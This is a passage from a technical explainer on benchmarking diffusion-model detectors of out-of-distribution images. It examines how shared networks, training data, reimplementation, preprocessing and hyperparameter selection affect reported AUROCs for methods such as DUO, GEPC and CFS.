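| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 1.388 | 1.001 | 1.454 | 1.546 |
| SVHN and CelebA | 1.104 | 1.000 | 1.622 | 1.890 |

The complexity score's sums are consistent with a shared network, although they could also arise if the compressed size dominated the score. The other sums are too large for a shared network. DDPM-OOD standardises its errors using ID images, which loosens the rule, but probably not enough to explain its sums. The later label therefore seems right for at least three of the five methods, and the *GEPC* table probably compares detectors that used different networks.

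### Running detectors on the same network

In the later paper, Rouzoumka and colleagues try to remove these differences by running every detector again. All detectors use the same trained network, image preprocessing and test split. The researchers also match the strength of the noise. If the noisy image is $a x + b\epsilon$, they describe the noise level by

$$\lambda = \log \frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

This is necessary because one of their two network families, improved-diffusion, uses integers for its noise levels, while the other, EDM, uses continuous values. They also report how many times each detector runs the network per image, which ranges from 1 to 364.

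They introduce their own detector, CFS, which runs the network once on a slightly noisy image and reads one or two internal layers. For each layer, it computes the mean and spread of every channel and measures how far these are from their usual values on ID images. The table gives the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA for four networks, labelled by family and training data. The last column gives the figures from earlier papers.

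| Detector | Improved, CIFAR-10 | EDM, CIFAR-10 | Improved, CelebA | EDM, CelebA | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 0.438 | 0.490 | 0.859 | 0.278 | 1.000 |
| DiffPath | 0.371 | 0.316 | 0.641 | 0.350 | 0.897 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.527 | 0.586 | 0.201 | 0.242 | 0.659 |
| GEPC | 0.487 | 0.317 | 0.975 | 0.545 | 0.999 |
| CFS, two layers | 0.524 | 0.468 | 0.907 | 0.957 | – |

When only the network changes, GEPC's score rises from 0.317, a severe failure, to 0.975, which is near-perfect detection. The network's family and its training data both affect the result.

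Using a network trained on CelebA may also be unfair on this pair. CelebA is the OOD dataset, so the network has already been trained on the kind of image that the detector is supposed to flag. This training hurts DDPM-OOD, as expected, because the network is good at restoring faces, but it helps GEPC and CFS considerably. CFS is near chance with networks trained on CIFAR-10, the only images that a user in the unsupervised setting would have.

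This may affect the twelve-pair results too, because DiffPath's network had already trained on faces when DiffPath beat DUO on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA. But training on faces isn't enough to guarantee a high score. On that pair, Javid and colleagues list 0.887 for DiffPath but only 0.513 for DiffPathV2, a later version that uses the same kind of network.

Means over the twelve pairs in the later paper are much more stable than single results. With all four networks, CFS comes first, followed by MSMA, DiffPath, GEPC and DDPM-OOD. The means range from 0.887 to 0.928 for the two-layer version of CFS and from 0.550 to 0.581 for DDPM-OOD. This is good evidence that the scoring rule makes a real difference when the network is held fixed.

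But the shared network almost guarantees that DDPM-OOD comes last. Six of the twelve pairs are three pairs and their reversals, and by the rule above, a score like DDPM-OOD's must average about 0.5 over them. Its averages are between 0.505 and 0.513. The other four detectors compare an image's statistics with those of ID images, so they can do well in both directions. In the DUO paper, DDPM-OOD has a higher mean than either DiffPath or GEPC. Giving every detector the same network puts some at a disadvantage because they depend on a network trained on the ID data. Rouzoumka and colleagues describe their task as detection relative to a set of reference images, not relative to the network's training data.

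Reimplementing a detector can also change its results. GEPC originally had a mean AUROC of 0.908 over nine pairs, using an improved-diffusion network trained on CelebA. In the later results, with the same kind of network and training data, its mean on those pairs was 0.757, and its AUROC on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 fell from 0.880 to 0.516. The same group produced both sets of figures, so unfamiliarity with the method can't explain the drop. The new version uses 8 network evaluations instead of 16 and shares code with the other detectors, either of which might have lowered the scores.

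On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, DDPM-OOD's AUROC is 0.944 in the DUO paper, 0.390 in the reprinted figures, and between 0.069 and 0.132 in the four new runs. The version used in the new runs measures restoration only by squared pixel error, which tends to be lower for easy images such as house numbers. Javid and colleagues say they used official code where it was available. Rouzoumka and colleagues left SCOPED and EigenScore out of the equalised comparison because they couldn't run them reliably under the shared protocol.

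### Training quality and error bars

Two networks of the same family, trained on the same images, can differ in how well they fit those images. A better fit may improve detection, as Dauncey and colleagues inferred from their weak VAE, or worsen it, as with Li and colleagues' RealNVP models. A longer training run may therefore raise or lower a detector's AUROC, and a table row that lists only the model family omits this difference in training.

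Published error bars often leave out variation between trained networks. Rouzoumka and colleagues repeated the CFS scoring with different random seeds and found a mean AUROC of 0.88609 on improved-diffusion, with a standard deviation of 0.00002. Switching to EDM changed the mean to 0.91618, a difference about 1,500 times the standard deviation. Their error bars reflect only the random noise in scoring, which is very small here, so they don't show how much the result would change if someone trained the network again.

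### How the images are prepared and grouped

The choice between cropping and resizing the OOD images can determine the result, as it did on LSUN for Ahmed and Courville's crude pixel model. Resizing is especially risky when only one dataset in a pair needs it, because interpolation smooths those images and a detector can respond to the smoothness. Barkley and colleagues shrink all images to 32×32 before enlarging them. This treats both datasets alike, but it can't undo smoothing already present in one of them.

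For greyscale pairs, a table also has to give the polarity (light on dark or dark on light), which determined whether the plain likelihood succeeded or failed on Havtorn and colleagues' FashionMNIST vs Omniglot. Papers don't all use the same convention, so "Omniglot" alone could mean either version. Brightness can affect results on colour images just as much.

The number of images used for each decision can also confuse comparisons. The typicality test was designed for batches, but Javid and colleagues apply it, along with DoS and WAIC, to single images. The typicality test's AUROC of 0.714 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN therefore doesn't contradict the perfect detection that Nalisnick and colleagues reported for batches of ten. Single-image and batch results need separate tables because detection is easier with five images from the same source than with one.

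### Choosing settings with OOD data

Most detectors have settings, such as a layer, a noise level or a weight. A developer who tries several values and keeps the one with the highest test AUROC will report too high a result.

Reporting the best of several settings inflates a detector's AUROC partly through luck. Suppose that ten settings are equally good and that each measured AUROC has an independent standard error of 0.010, which is typical for an AUROC of 0.90 with 500 images on each side. The highest of the ten measurements will exceed the true AUROC by about 0.015 on average. In practice the excess is smaller, because all ten settings score the same images, so their errors are correlated. Larger test sets reduce it further.

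The other reason is that a setting can suit only one OOD dataset, and larger test sets don't fix this. For example, DUO uses a weight $\gamma$ to balance denoising error against sensitivity. Javid and colleagues report four weightings, and choosing the best one for each pair would raise the mean from 0.897 to 0.919. That gain comes from tuning $\gamma$ alone, and a developer could also tune the layer, the noise levels and the number of random directions this way.

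Keeping the validation images separate from the test images doesn't solve this if both come from the same dataset. When Javid and colleagues tuned DUO on separate OOD images, mostly from CelebA, the mean AUROC rose only because of the three pairs with CelebA as the OOD dataset, which gained 0.099 on average. The average over the other nine pairs fell slightly.

A stricter approach is to tune on a different OOD dataset. Ren and colleagues used notMNIST to choose the settings for FashionMNIST vs MNIST. For bacteria, they tuned on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on those discovered later, which resembles what a user could do in practice. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level of their diffusion-based detector on SVHN vs CelebA and kept it for every other test, including tests on text. How well either approach works depends on how closely the validation data resembles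 the later OOD images, and notMNIST's letters are fairly similar to MNIST's digits.

### Choosing settings from ID images alone

The rotated and flipped ID images that set DUO's weight also determine which layer it reads. The selection has four steps.

1. Rotate each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and also flip it upside down.
2. For every candidate layer and five noise levels, compute the sensitivity of the original and altered images.
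3. Calculate the AUROC for separating the altered images from the originals, average it over the alterations and noise levels, and keep the layer with the highest average.
4. For that layer, keep the three noise levels at which the sensitivity of the unaltered images varies least relative to its mean.

The weight comes from the same altered images. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be the amounts by which the alterations raise the average denoising error and the average sensitivity, in standard deviations of the ID scores. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two signals on ID images. The weight that best separates the averages is

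$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R + \Delta_J)}$$

For CIFAR-10, $\Delta_R = 0.439$, $\Delta_J = 2.629$ and $\rho = -0.096$, which gives $\gamma = 0.206$. DUO therefore relies mostly on sensitivity for this dataset. For CelebA, altering the faces raises both signals by about two standard deviations, and the weight is 0.507.

This makes the comparison fairer, because DUO can't adapt its settings to each OOD dataset. But using altered images assumes something about what OOD images will be like. Rotating a photograph changes the arrangement of its contents but not its colours, its brightness or most of its texture. The procedure therefore favours layers that respond to arrangement, and it doesn't test whether a layer would respond to an unfamiliar texture.

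GEPC makes nearly the opposite assumption, that ID images look much the same after flips and rotations, whereas DUO treats some of these changes as departures from the ID data. DUO's assumption seems more realistic for CIFAR-10, where its chosen layer separates the altered photographs from the originals with an average AUROC of 0.87. GEPC's assumption would probably fit better for microscope images of tissue, which have no natural upright position. The altered images would then be as typical as the originals, so every layer would have an AUROC of about 0.5 and DUO's choice of layer would be close to arbitrary. Rouzoumka and colleagues acknowledge that GEPC may do worse on data with a strong orientation.

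Someone also has to invent suitable alterations for each kind of data. When Javid and colleagues applied DUO to the recorded movements of simulated robots, they used random noise, time-step shuffling and time reversal instead of rotations.

CFS selects its layers without altering images. It adds noise to each ID image several times and computes

$$\frac{\text{variance of the layer's features between ID images}}{\text{variance between noisy copies of the same image}}$$

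A high ratio means that the layer distinguishes between images and isn't easily disturbed by noise. With improved-diffusion, the pair of layers that Rouzoumka and colleagues chose had a mean AUROC of 0.886, against 0.895 for the best pair in hindsight. The selection rule assumes that features which vary among ID images will also reveal OOD images. A feature that stays constant across ID images and changes only for OOD images could be an excellent detector, but it would add nothing to the numerator.

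ID-only selection also leaves open how the developers chose the rule itself. DUO sums the three largest eigenvalues of its sensitivity matrix and reaches a mean AUROC of 0.897, while summing all of them gives 0.862. Javid and colleagues state that they tuned nothing on OOD data, and summing one, two or three eigenvalues gives similar results. But anyone who reads these comparisons before designing a new detector will learn from the benchmark's OOD datasets, even if the new detector selects its settings from ID images alone.

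### What a table has to state

Readers can attribute a difference between two rows to the detectors only if the table or its caption gives each network's family, its training data, how long it trained and how many training runs the figure covers. The table should mark every pair whose OOD dataset was part of that training data. It must also distinguish new runs from reprinted figures and state whose code produced each one. For WAIC and other scores that combine several terms, the table or caption should also give the units.

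Image preparation needs the same care, including the original sizes, the order of cropping and resizing, the polarity of greyscale images and the number of images per decision. For each setting, authors should say which values they tried and which data they used to choose between them. AUROCs for individual pairs, in both directions where possible, let readers check the labels as well as the means.

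Authors who can't rerun every older detector can at least include one simple score that appears in both tables, such as the diffusion model's plain likelihood, and check whether its values match. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the likelihood's AUROC is 0.091 in *GEPC* and 0.545 in the DUO paper. Rows from these two tables shouldn't be combined into one ranking when even the simplest baseline differs this much.
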